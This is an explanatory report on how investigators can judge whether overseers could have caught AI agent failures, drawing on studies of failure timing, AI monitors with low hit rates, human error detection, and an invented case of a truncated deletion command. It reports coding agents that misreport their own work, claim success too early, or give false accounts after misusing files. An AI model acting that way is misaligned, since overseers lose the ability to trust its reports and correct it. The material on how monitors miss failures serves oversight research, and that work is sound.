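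Rules on access matter as much as the retention period. EU data protection law requires employers to collect no more personal data than their purpose needs. The AI Act classes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour as high-risk, so an employer who used one to score overseers would take on the duties described above. A company could go further and use the recordings only to investigate incidents. It would then have to decide whether the findings could lead to discipline. Ruling out discipline entirely might encourage overseers to accept being recorded, but it would also protect someone who had approved requests for months without reading any of them.

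Overseers also have reason to want a record of what they were shown. If the company in the earlier example had saved the approval window, investigators could see that it displayed 80 of the command's 210 characters and that the overseer never pressed "Show more". They might still ask why she approved a command she had not seen in full. If they had only the trajectory, they would see her approval next to the complete command, and she would have to persuade them from memory that most of it had been hidden.

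## When does an AI agent's failure become visible in its record?

Even an overseer who reads every step of an agent's run as it appears can't catch a failure before the record contains some sign of it. The agent may have made the mistake that caused the failure many steps earlier, and until a sign appears, the record can look just like that of a successful run. Before investigators decide that an overseer acted too late, they need to know at which step the first sign appeared.

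### Three marks on a failed run

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,184 failed runs of coding agents, which work by typing commands into a terminal. The runs covered 89 tasks and 21 agents (seven models, each with three versions of the surrounding software). A step is one turn of reasoning followed by one action. Annotators marked up to three steps in each run:

- **The decisive error** is the error that determined the eventual failure. It need not be the agent's first error.
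- **Lock-in** is the point after which the annotators saw no successful recovery. Recovery may still have been possible.
- **The first observable sign** is the first outward evidence of the failure, such as an error message. Some runs have none.

The median decisive error came at step 7, the median lock-in at about step 12, and the median first sign at about step 16, counting only runs that had a sign. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

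The median recovery window was only one step, although the median decisive error (step 7) and the median lock-in (step 12) were five steps apart. A median of differences is not the same as a difference between medians. Suppose three runs have their decisive errors at steps 1, 7 and 14 and lock in at steps 12, 8 and 15. The median error and lock-in are again at steps 7 and 12, but the windows are 11, 1 and 1 steps, so the median window is 1. In the real data, 39% of the runs had no window, while 239 runs (20%) had more than ten steps. Zhao and colleagues put the delay before the first sign at around ten steps, but they seem to have compared medians, so the typical delay within a run may be different.

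The annotators assigned all three marks after reading complete runs that they knew had failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then checked each run and settled the final version. Their agreement on the three steps was at least 0.94, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But both started from the same draft, so they might have agreed less if they had worked from scratch.

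The 21 agents are also dated. They used models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none completed more than 45% of the tasks, so current agents may fail at different points.

### The website in the wrong directory

One failed run shows how long the first sign of failure can take to appear. An agent using GPT-5 had to build a website inside a git repository, a folder whose changes the program git tracks. At step 2, it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing and the agent assumed it had worked, but the agent was still outside the repository. By step 6 it was locked into the wrong directory, and it spent the next 16 steps writing the pages there. At step 23 it tried to save its work with git, which returned the message "not a git repository". This first sign came 21 steps after the decisive error and 17 steps after lock-in.

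An overseer watching at step 2 would have had little evidence of a failure, because a successful move also prints nothing. She could have asked for the name of the current directory, but nothing in the record gave her a particular reason to. Step 6 is less clear. In the excerpt Zhao and colleagues publish, two git commands at that step also return nothing. Git normally prints a message whether such commands succeed or fail, so someone who knew it well might have found the silence odd. The "first observable sign" therefore depends partly on what the reader knows.

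Lock-in at step 6 was not the overseer's deadline for stepping in either, because the agent had only put files in the wrong place, and anyone who noticed at step 15 could presumably have moved them. Lock-in describes what the agent did without help. It would be much closer to a deadline for the overseer if the agent had done something irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a database.

In another run, the evidence was available when the agent made the error. The agent tried to use sudo, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got a message that sudo could not be found. This meant only that sudo was not installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission to create a shared folder in the required location and created it somewhere else.

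Zhao and colleagues attribute 58% of decisive errors to information that was available but that the agent ignored, forgot or misinterpreted. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which used AI-assisted annotation on 95 failures of multi-agent systems, similarly reports that most of the trajectories already contained evidence that would have stopped the failure. The evidence in these runs was not necessarily observable to an overseer.

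### Was there one decisive step?

For *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three annotators label each of 486 failed runs. The annotators often found the critical error in the middle of the run or later. The agents handled customer requests or worked on large software projects, and they usually gathered information for a long time before making an important decision. The annotators agreed almost perfectly on the customer-service runs (0.91) but less well on the long coding runs (0.67).

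Qi and colleagues also counted every error in a separate sample of 50 failed runs and found 381, or between seven and eight per run. The agents later repaired 62% of the 331 errors that were not critical. Zhao and colleagues found that agents had recovered from at least one error in 71% of their successful runs. An overseer who stepped in at every visible error would often interrupt an agent that was about to correct itself.

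All these studies rely on someone's judgment about which error mattered. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this instead in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They took a failed run, restored the exact situation after a given step, and let the same agent continue from there many times. The share of continuations that succeed estimates the agent's chance of success at that point. If that chance falls sharply across one step, that step contains the error that mattered.

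In one run, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations started just before step 6 and in none of 32 started just after it. At step 6, the agent ran an ordinary file search that led it to the wrong part of the program. Nothing had broken yet, and a reader of the record would have had little reason to examine that step closely.

Shen and colleagues built such curves for 47 failed runs of one coding agent and used four AI models to label the first mistake in each run. The models labelled a step 162 times, and in 107 of those cases (66%) the agent's measured chance of success did not fall at that step. Two of the models, GPT-5.5 and o3, gave the same answer on only 21 of 57 runs. The newest two, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, each labelled a mistake in eight of ten successful runs, and in all ten when the researchers repeated the test with a weaker agent. The researchers could also test ten labels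 from a human annotator, and the chance of success did not fall at five of them.

In 30 of the 47 runs, the agent's prospects declined gradually, with no single step accounting for half of the total loss. An annotator asked to name the decisive error in such a run has to pick one without the facts to support the choice.

The measurements also have weaknesses. Most labelled steps had as few as 16 continuations on each side, so chance could hide a drop of 10 or 15 points. The judge models named the step with the largest drop in only 7 of 188 answers, but even a perfect judge would have scored badly, because the researchers' own procedure found the right step only 28% of the time in simulations. Both agents used Qwen models on the same set of coding tasks, and all four judges came from OpenAI.

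Even so, these results are a good reason to distrust a finding that "the failure began at step 7". The broader claim that coding agents tend to fail early is better supported, because the largest drop came a median of 28% of the way through the run. Shen and colleagues also define lock-in more carefully, using a point of no return. This is the first step at which they could be 95% confident that the agent's chance of success was below 15%, provided the same was true at every later step they tested. It came a median of six steps after the largest drop. Because this measure is based on repeated continuations, it is less likely to classify a run as hopeless when the agent was only unlucky.

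### A monitor that didn't know the outcome

To find out whether a reviewer could have caught the failures as they happened, Zhao and colleagues gave another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, only the beginning of a run and asked whether a failure had already locked in. They tested this monitor on 2,659 excerpts from 300 failed and 300 successful runs, without revealing how any of them ended. In one version, they gave it only the name of the task along with the excerpt, and in the other they added the main requirements. The table shows how often it flagged failures that had already locked in.

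| Cause of the failure | Task name only | With requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored requirement | 3% | 22% |
| False assumption | 15% | 32% |
| Lack of capability | 12% | 30% |
| Problem in the environment | 38% | 42% |
| All failures | 18.2% | 28.8% |

Knowing the requirements made little difference when the environment was at fault, probably because the resulting error messages look bad whatever the task is. It mattered most when the agent had ignored an instruction, since a reader can't recognize the violation without knowing the instruction. An overseer who approves actions without the original request in front of her has similar trouble recognizing violations.

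The monitor's flags were correct 82% of the time, though that share would be lower in a workplace where far fewer than half of all runs fail. The monitor flagged only 2% to 3% of early excerpts from successful runs.

The monitor's median lead time was zero, and it flagged between 3.7% and 8.7% of failures before lock-in. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it lacked foresight. But they asked it whether a run had *already* locked in, which partly explains the result. A perfect monitor would answer no until lock-in, so it would also have had no lead time. The low hit rate is better evidence that the failures were hard to catch, because the monitor missed most of them even after lock-in.

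Two other studies directly tested whether failure could be predicted early, and also found that warnings came late. *BAGEN* (2026) had models predict whether an agent could still finish its task within its budget. In runs that eventually failed, the models still answered yes more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone, and this rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested whether measures of a model's uncertainty could predict failure across 15 combinations of models and tasks, and found them of limited use until the run was nearly over.

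### A thin record or a weak reviewer?

A reviewer who misses a failure may have had too little to read, or may have read badly. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench* (a different group, despite the names), point out that a thin record and a weak method can produce the same score. They compare three stages at which someone might review an agent:

- **Before the run**, only the agent's configuration exists. The reviewer can ask whether it has permissions that the task doesn't need.
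- **During the run**, part of the trajectory exists, and the reviewer can ask whether the run is likely to fail.
- **Afterwards**, the reviewer has the whole trajectory and can ask whether the run failed, and at which step.

The scores from different stages are not comparable, because each stage has its own questions, data and measures. The researchers could isolate the effect of the evidence only within the middle stage, where they gave the same programs the first 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each run. These programs used features such as the number of steps and how the steps depended on each other, rather than interpreting the text as a person would.

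A program's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 0.5. The researchers set 0.70 as the minimum for a useful warning. On 376 coding runs, the best program for early excerpts scored 0.81 with only the first quarter of each run. On 660 customer-service runs, no program reached 0.70 even with the complete run, and the best score rose only from 0.64 to 0.67.

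The coding result is less impressive than it looks, because failed runs tended to be shorter and a program that used only the size of the excerpt scored 0.79. A real overseer who sees ten steps couldn't use this clue in the same way, since she doesn't know whether they are a quarter of a 40-step run or a tenth of a 100-step one. In the customer-service runs, a longer record hardly helped these programs, but a reviewer who understood the conversations might have done much better.

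Investigators can separate the two explanations by holding one constant and changing the other. *Failure as a Process* used the same model as its monitor throughout, and the monitor's hit rate rose by more than half when it received the task requirements, so part of its weakness was missing information. In an experiment on diagnosing failed runs, described below, Claude Haiku 5.5 read the same records twice, and its score rose from 32 to 47 points when it could reason for longer, so part of the weakness there was in the reviewer. To run the same kind of test for a human overseer, investigators would give one group of comparable people the approval window as it was and another group the full trajectory.

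Human annotators, like the reviewers they are used to grade, can misidentify the step at which a run went wrong. The best model in *CatchBench*'s main comparison chose the same step as the annotators in 45% of 126 failed runs. The results of Shen and colleagues suggest that some of its answers that were scored as wrong may have been as good as the annotators' answers.

### Explaining a failure and preventing it

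In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) avoid labels by testing whether a reviewer's correction works. Their agents handled refunds, product recalls and stock for a simulated online shop. A reviewer chose one step in a failed run and one replacement action. The researchers restored the situation before that step, carried out the replacement, and let the original agent continue from there five times.

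The agent might have succeeded on a second try anyway, so the researchers also repeated its original action at the same step and subtracted that success rate. This matters because when they restarted failed runs at a random step with no correction, the agents succeeded 28% of the time.

In the first test, reviewers saw the complete run and knew that it had failed. In the second, they supervised the run as it unfolded. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor could allow the action or replace it. The supervisor could intervene only once and did not know how the run would end. The researchers mixed 25 successful runs with the 62 failed ones to count false alarms. Four models took both tests, and the table shows how many percentage points their corrections added to the success rate on the failed runs.

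| Model | Afterwards | Live | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | −14.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | −4.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | −1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | +3.2 |

GPT-6.1 Sol was among the stronger of the 13 models that explained failures afterwards, but it scored lowest of the five that supervised live. Its drop was the only statistically significant one of the four. Canale and Soulis therefore have one clear example of a model that was better at explaining failures than at preventing them, and no evidence that this is typical.

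Sol seems to have noticed when runs were going wrong, since it intervened in all 62 of the failing runs and in only 3 of the 25 successful ones. But it tended to step in early, and 81% of its interventions on failing runs made the agent read something, such as a policy document. The other supervisors did this less than half the time. The agent then had to make the important decision itself, and could repeat its mistake. In 40% of the runs, Sol stepped in earlier than the step it chose when it reviewed the same run afterwards.

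The other supervisors also intervened in nearly all the failing runs, a far higher rate than the 28.8% hit rate of the monitor in *Failure as a Process*, but the tests were very different. A supervisor had an average of 17 chances to intervene per run and needed to take only one, while the monitor had to judge each excerpt separately. Canale and Soulis had also selected runs in which the agent's failure was systematic, and all the failing runs came from small models. An intervention also does not prove that the supervisor had understood the problem.

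A successful correction also doesn't identify the original cause. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, a reviewer can fix the run either by making the agent read the policy or by correcting the payment. An overseer may have had no chance of noticing the skipped document, but she could still prevent the harm if the approval request at step 40 showed her the amount and the rule for calculating it.

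The reviewers in these live tests were all AI models or statistical programs, so an investigator can't use their scores to estimate how often a person would notice the same failure. A model reads all the text it receives, while a human overseer may skim it or be busy with something else. The overseer may also know things about the shop and its customers that aren't in the record. The studies' step counts don't show how long the overseer had to notice the failure, because seventeen steps could take an agent less than a minute or most of an afternoon.

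## How often do people notice an agent's error that they could find?

In recent experiments, people reviewing AI systems' work missed roughly half of the errors they could have found. Some of these errors were already on the screen, while others appeared only if the reviewer thought of the right test and ran it. An investigator has to treat the two kinds differently.

### Six small programs

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to write six short Python functions with a coding agent. The agent wrote each function, and an automatic check then reported whether it passed. Participants could not move on until the function passed, but the researchers had warned them that the check covered only basic functionality.

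Each participant received six functions. Two were correct, two had a visible failure, where the check failed and a comment explained the problem, and two had a silent defect, where the code was wrong but passed the check. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, reopen the requirements and question the agent. Smart glasses recorded their gaze and the view in front of them, and software recorded the screen, typing and cursor movements on the same clock. No investigator of the accidents described earlier had such a full record of the operator.

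The researchers had usable results for 71 silent-defect cases. Participants repaired 28 of them, or 39%, but the rate varied greatly with the task.

| Task | Silent defect | Example that would expose it | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes | Also merges back-to-back classes | One class starts exactly when another ends | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| List who attended each class | Drops a member from every class after the first | One member attends two classes | 3 of 12 (25%) |
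| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first reading listed, not the latest | Two readings listed out of order | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps a member's first request listed, not the earliest | An earlier request appears further down the list | 5 of 11 (45%) |
| Merge duplicate tags | Ends up treating "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | The same tag in capitals and small letters | 6 of 12 (50%) |
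| Total each member's bill | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 (75%) |

The 39% is therefore an average over six particular defects, and it would have been much lower if the others had been as hard to find as the back-to-back classes. The researchers' pilot did not reveal these differences in difficulty. An investigator who already knows what an error was will probably be no better at judging how hard it was to find.

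### From checking to repairing

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each participant got with each silent defect. In the billing task, rerunning the supplied example was a generic extra check. Testing a cancelled charge was relevant to the requirements but could not expose the defect. Testing a charge with an equal refund could expose it, because the total should have been zero. The participant then had to recognise that the result was wrong and repair the code.

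| Stage reached | First round (36 cases) | Second round (35 cases) | Both (71 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made any check beyond the required one | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Made a relevant check | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Repaired it | 9 | 17 | 26 |

Participants repaired two more defects without a relevant check, at least one of them by reading the code.

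In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect. The participant ran no extra checks in six of those cases, ran only generic ones in 23, and tested for a different problem in five. In another five failures, the participant produced the evidence but did not recognise what it meant. In the last four, the participant recognised the defect but failed to repair it.

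Participants recognised the defect in 30 of the 35 cases (86%) in which a relevant check had exposed it. Most of the difficulty was in exposing the defect. An overseer who came across the same output by chance would probably recognise the defect less often, because someone who thinks of testing a refund already suspects that refunds might go wrong.

The second round also shows that expectations matter. After the first round, participants saw how their three functions had done. They were no more likely to make an extra check in the second round, but they repaired 51% of the defects, up from 28%. One said that the results had made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Practice may have helped too. The first-round rate is probably the better guide to how an overseer with no particular reason for suspicion would do, although two of the three functions were faulty even in that round.

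A visible failure may also make people more alert to errors, but perhaps not for long. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct function came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

### Displayed errors and findable errors

The code for merging classes contained "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than". The editor displayed this comparison, so anyone who read the code could see the cause of the error. The symptom, two classes wrongly merged, appeared on screen only after someone entered a class that started at the exact minute another ended.

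An overseer may have been able to find an error even though her screen did not display it. After the incident, an investigator who knows which test reveals the error can run it and see the wrong result. Writing that the error "was visible" then confuses what the overseer could have found with what she was shown.

The Royal Majesty's officers also had to make a comparison to find their error, but they had only a few to choose from, and good seamanship required them to make one. Someone reviewing code can choose from an almost unlimited number of tests. To decide whether an error in code was detectable, investigators have to ask how likely a comparable reviewer with the same requirements was to think of a test that would reveal it, or to spot it by reading the code. Differences in that likelihood may partly explain the results for the billing and class tasks, since anyone checking a bill might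 think of refunds, while classes that meet at the same minute are easier to overlook.

For the class task, a finding might read: "The faulty line was on screen in the editor. No display showed its effect, but the reviewer could have produced that effect by entering two back-to-back classes. One of 12 people who did the same task found and fixed the defect."

The visible failures were different because the check flagged them. Dissanayake and colleagues write that participants readily identified these faults, but the paper gives no success rate. A success rate would have been weak evidence of how often people notice errors anyway, because participants could not continue until the check passed.

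### Activity, confidence and gaze

In 37 of the 43 failures, the participant had made at least one extra check, and some participants had asked the agent to test its own work. A log of many test runs and questions can therefore look like careful oversight even if none of the tests could have exposed the error. Investigators need to read each test and work out what it could have revealed.

Long gaps in typing are not evidence of neglect either. Participants spent 62% of the time without typing when they repaired the defect, compared with 43% when they missed it, and may have been reading or thinking during the gaps. They also spent longer on the tasks in which they found the defect (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8), but some of the extra time went to repairing the code.

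Participants' confidence was almost useless for telling whether they had succeeded. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures (79%). An overseer who says after an incident that she was sure the work was correct may well be telling the truth, but her certainty is not evidence that she checked it properly.

Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, as long as the researchers compared each person with themselves. The sixteen participants who repaired one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the defect they repaired. An investigator could ask an overseer whether she checked this piece of work more or less carefully than usual. But the participants answered right after each task, before they knew the outcome, which an overseer under investigation would already know.

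Gaze was not a reliable marker of success. Across all the cases, participants who repaired the defect made fewer fixations per minute than those who missed it (147 against 167). But the 16 people with one success and one failure made about seven more fixations per minute in the successful task. These figures describe how often the eyes came to rest over a whole task, so they don't test whether a look at the faulty line would have been informative. In another eye-tracking experiment, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), software engineers looked longer at code labeled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly.

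### Checking an agent that uses the web

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of 12 people each. All the participants worked for a large technology company, and eight took part in both of the first two studies. The agent, Magentic-UI, looked things up and carried out tasks in a web browser. The researchers did not plant any of its errors.

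In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. The result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. These figures combine the agent's mistakes with the participants' failure to correct them, so they are not rates of noticing. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Another participant noticed that one of six recipes was missing but decided that five were probably enough, so people can notice an error and still leave it uncorrected.

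In the pizza task, one participant could have seen the error without running any test. The browser showed two items in the cart, but the participant read and believed the agent's claim in its log that it had added three.

In the second study, participants judged finished work with the help of one of three summaries. They identified 39% of wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited explanation, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the checklist's tasks may have been easier. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

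The third study compared an improved checklist with the ordinary record of the agent's steps, using 12 new participants and balancing the tasks. Accuracy was 77.1% with the checklist and 72.9% without it. The published figures imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each, so the whole difference came from how they judged correct answers. Participants took about 230 seconds to catch an error with the checklist and 271 without it. But when they missed an error, they were more confident with the checklist, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

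The checklist may have misled the overseers. The researchers filled it in from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met received a green tick. An investigator should record whether the screen showed the error, omitted it, or displayed a statement that contradicted it, because accepting a false tick is a different mistake from ignoring a red cross.

### Skill and false alarms

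According to *Keeping an Eye on AI*, error detection depends on the overseer's capability, the errors and the available interventions. Dissanayake and colleagues found some evidence that capability matters. Beginners repaired 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, who had rated their own skill. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Investigators choosing people for a replay test should probably match the overseer's programming skill first and her familiarity with the tool second.

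A larger experiment had similar results. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge whether statements about what a piece of code does were correct. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct statements but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both. They missed about half of the errors even though they could see each statement and knew that their job was to judge it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors.

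The false-alarm rates vary more than these hit rates, which are close together. The values of d′ (how well people could tell errors from correct work) are rough because the table treats each judgment as a yes-or-no decision and pools all the participants.

| Study | Errors caught | Correct work rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and Murali | 49% | 26% | 0.6 |
| *EduPanel* | 44% | 10% | 1.1 |
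| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 54% | 4% | 1.8 |

The programmers who judged statements could barely tell good ones from bad. The people who checked the web agent could tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well but accepted many wrong ones, so being more suspicious would have helped them more than it would have helped the programmers. The same calculation is not possible for *Looks Fine to Me*, because Dissanayake and colleagues do not report how often participants found fault with correct code.

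The short tasks could bias the rates in either direction. A defect is easier to find in one function than in a large program, but participants had little to lose by missing it. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to justify more effort. The planted defects also had to pass the automatic check, so they were probably harder to find than an agent's typical mistake.

### What developers do at work

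In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, 12 of them at one company, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits before a task, planning it with the agent, watching the agent work, and reviewing the result. They rarely watched the agent work, and Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the tasks were small and the agent finished them quickly. Agents now take on longer tasks, so this may have changed, but an investigator should not assume that a developer was watching just because the agent's steps appeared on her screen.

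Many developers took shortcuts when they reviewed results. They treated a sensible plan as evidence that the agent had followed it, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries and tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer, however, said they read and approved every line. In a substitution test, many of these developers would probably excuse a colleague who had not looked beyond a passing test, even though this habit misses silent defects.

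The interviews don't show how many errors the developers missed, and records of real work are not much better. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 23% of them, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by claiming success too early. When the record showed a problem being resolved, the developer had to correct the agent explicitly in 91% of cases. But they counted only problems that drew an objection, which leaves out errors that an agent corrected before anyone complained and errors that nobody noticed. The unnoticed errors may worry developers most. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), 13 of 21 experienced users named subtle bugs that pass review as a leading concern.

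*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) comes closer to a rate for errors that arose naturally. One person worked with a team of AI agents on three real experiments and detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by the agents under the team's lead agent. The person might have caught more, but other agents often caught errors first. The percentages leave out any error that nobody found. To measure how much overseers miss in ordinary work, a company would need to have other reviewers thoroughly examine a random sample of the work the overseers had accepted, without telling the reviewers which pieces were already under suspicion.

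## How would a review of one failed approval proceed?

In this invented case, a developer supervises three AI coding agents, A, B and C, in narrow windows side by side. At 14:37:20, agent B asks to run a command that deletes a folder and everything in it. The approval window shows only the first 40 characters, `rm -r /data/shop/uploads/customer-files/`, followed by three dots. The missing last word is "live". Agent B was supposed to delete the test copy, which has the same path except that it ends in "test". A small arrow beside the command would have opened the full text.

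A developer approves a request after three seconds, and an online shop loses its customers' files. She has approved 41 other requests in the same hour, all harmless. Her company asks a review team whether she should have caught this one.

### Records and clocks

The team first saves the trajectory, the approval log, the software version, her window layout and the storage server's log. In a real company, some of these might not exist. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, in the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, says companies must switch on the export of usage data. Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, adds that the exported data omits users' prompts and the details of each tool call by default. Investigators could therefore find proof that someone approved a request but no record of its contents.

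They also need to know who or what approved it. Logs from Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product, record whether a decision came from the user or an automatic rule. Here the log shows that the developer pressed a key.

The team may ask agent B why it chose that folder, but should not rely on its answer. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) calls agents' explanations of themselves a "post-hoc mirage" and prefers records that other software made at the time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, provides some evidence for this caution. Among the harmful cases in which the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing was wrong in 68% and gave a false account in 11%.

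The reviewer also needs to correct for the difference between the two clocks. Both machines recorded the same upload that morning, at 11:05:14 on the developer's laptop and 11:05:10 on the server, so the server is four seconds behind. A second shared event that afternoon shows the same gap. The server's log puts the start of the deletion at 14:37:20, which is 14:37:24 by the laptop's clock, one second after the developer approved it. Without the correction, the deletion would appear to start three seconds before the approval, as if agent B had not waited for permission. Claude Code can also pass an identifier to each command it runs, according to Anthropic, which helps investigators match a request to the command's own records when clocks disagree.

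### The screen, the other work and the last chance to refuse

The team rebuilds the screen with each window at its saved width. The command is 44 characters long, so a reviewer who opened it in a full-width window would see "live" at once and not understand how anyone could miss it.

This design is common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of research and commercial products, reports that most approval prompts in actual use show a raw command on one line, which gives the user little information.

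The developer also had other work. Agent A had just reported 14 failed tests, agent C was waiting for her to review a long change, and a colleague had sent her a message. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers in which 58% found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents.

The team then looks at the 41 earlier requests. Eleven of them deleted something, always temporary files or test data. Nine were too long for the window, and the operator did not open the full text of any of these nine.

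| Time (laptop clock) | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 13:38 to 14:36 | She approves 41 harmless requests | Recorded |
| About 14:31 | Agent B confuses the live folder with the test copy | Inferred from its commands |
| 14:36:40 | She opens agent A's failed tests | Recorded |
| 14:37:05 | A colleague's message arrives | Recorded. Whether she read it is unknown |
| 14:37:20 | The approval window opens | Recorded |
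| 14:37:20 | The window cuts off the word "live" | Inferred from the rebuilt screen |
| 14:37:20 to 14:37:23 | Where she looks | Unknown |
| 14:37:23 | She approves without opening the full command | Recorded |
| 14:37:24 to 14:37:31 | The server deletes the folder | Recorded, with times corrected by four seconds |
| 14:39:02 | She writes to the colleague that agent B is "just clearing the test uploads" | Recorded |

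Agent B would have waited indefinitely for an answer, so the operator could have prevented the loss by refusing at any time before 14:37:23. The shop had no recent backup, so after that she would have had to realise her mistake and stop the command within eight seconds to save even some of the files.

### Six separate answers

The team can now answer the six questions about detectability:

1. Did any system record the problem? Yes, the trajectory contains the full command.
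2. Did a display show it? Only in part. The window showed that the command would delete something, but not the word that made it dangerous.
3. Could someone with her tasks and attention have noticed it? She could have noticed the three dots and pressed the arrow. The team needs a replay test to find out how likely this was.
4. Did she look at it? Nobody knows. She approved with a keyboard shortcut, which she could have pressed without looking at the window.
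5. Did she understand it? Probably not. Her message at 14:39 suggests that she thought agent B was deleting the test copy.
6. Was there still time to act? Yes, until she approved.

The three seconds are weaker evidence against her than they seem. She could have read the window's dozen or so words in that time, and a longer look would not have revealed the missing word. A reviewer who wrote that she "approved in three seconds" would imply that she caused the loss by hurrying, although a slower reader could have made the same mistake.

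### The replay test

The team recruits 24 developers who have similar experience with the same tool and don't know what happened. It randomly assigns 12 to the original window and 12 to a version that shows the full path. Each participant supervises three agents, with the same failed tests and messages the developer had, and receives ten harmless requests and the deletion. Before the test, the team decides to call the failure detectable if at least 80% of comparable developers would refuse the deletion.

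With the original window, 2 of 12 developers refuse the deletion (17%, with an exact 95% interval of about 2% to 48%). These 12 also refuse 6 of their 120 harmless requests (5%). With the full path, 9 of the 12 other developers refuse the deletion (75%, with an interval of about 43% to 95%).

The result for the original window is far below the team's 80% standard, and even the top of its interval is below half, so the failure was not detectable by that standard. The counts alone are weak evidence that anyone recognised the danger. If developers refused 5% of requests regardless of content, two or more of the 12 would still refuse the deletion about 12% of the time. But the logs show that both people who refused had pressed the arrow first, so they had probably read "live".

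The comparison also supports the claim that the cut-off path mattered. If the two windows worked equally well, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about once in 80 such tests. The team still can't tell whether the full path would meet the 80% standard, because the interval runs from well below it to well above it.

The team also needs to count how many harmless requests the second group refused. If that group refused 5% of them, its sensitivity (d′) would be about 2.3, compared with 0.7 for the first group. If it refused 40%, its d′ would be only 0.9, and much of the apparent improvement would come from people refusing more of everything.

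People who know they are being tested are probably more vigilant than they would be at work. These participants also received one dangerous request in 11, instead of one in 42, and had less time to get used to approving harmless ones. The refusal rates are probably higher than they would be at work, so the finding about the original window is stronger, but the 75% is a poor forecast for normal working conditions.

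The earlier requests may matter a lot. According to the website Hyrax, people in an Anthropic test caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Artificial tests can also make people less careful, because nobody loses real files. The team can't measure either effect from its own replay, though participants who expect a trick seem more likely to be too vigilant than too careless.

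A clear description doesn't guarantee a refusal either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of errands. Of the 34 who had to approve every action, 12 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, although the prompt described the deletion plainly and it was not part of the task. They spent an average of about eight seconds on each request, so they were not just clicking as fast as they could.

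The replay can't show where this developer looked. It also can't show that she would have refused if she had seen the full path, since three of the 12 who saw it approved anyway. Both groups had three agents to supervise, so the replay doesn't show how much the workload contributed. To measure that, the team would need another group supervising only one agent.

### Matching findings to remedies

| Finding | Evidence that would support it | Remedy | The invented case |
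|---|---|---|---|
| Missing display | Nothing asked or warned the overseer | A confirmation the agent can't skip, or narrower permissions | No, a request appeared |
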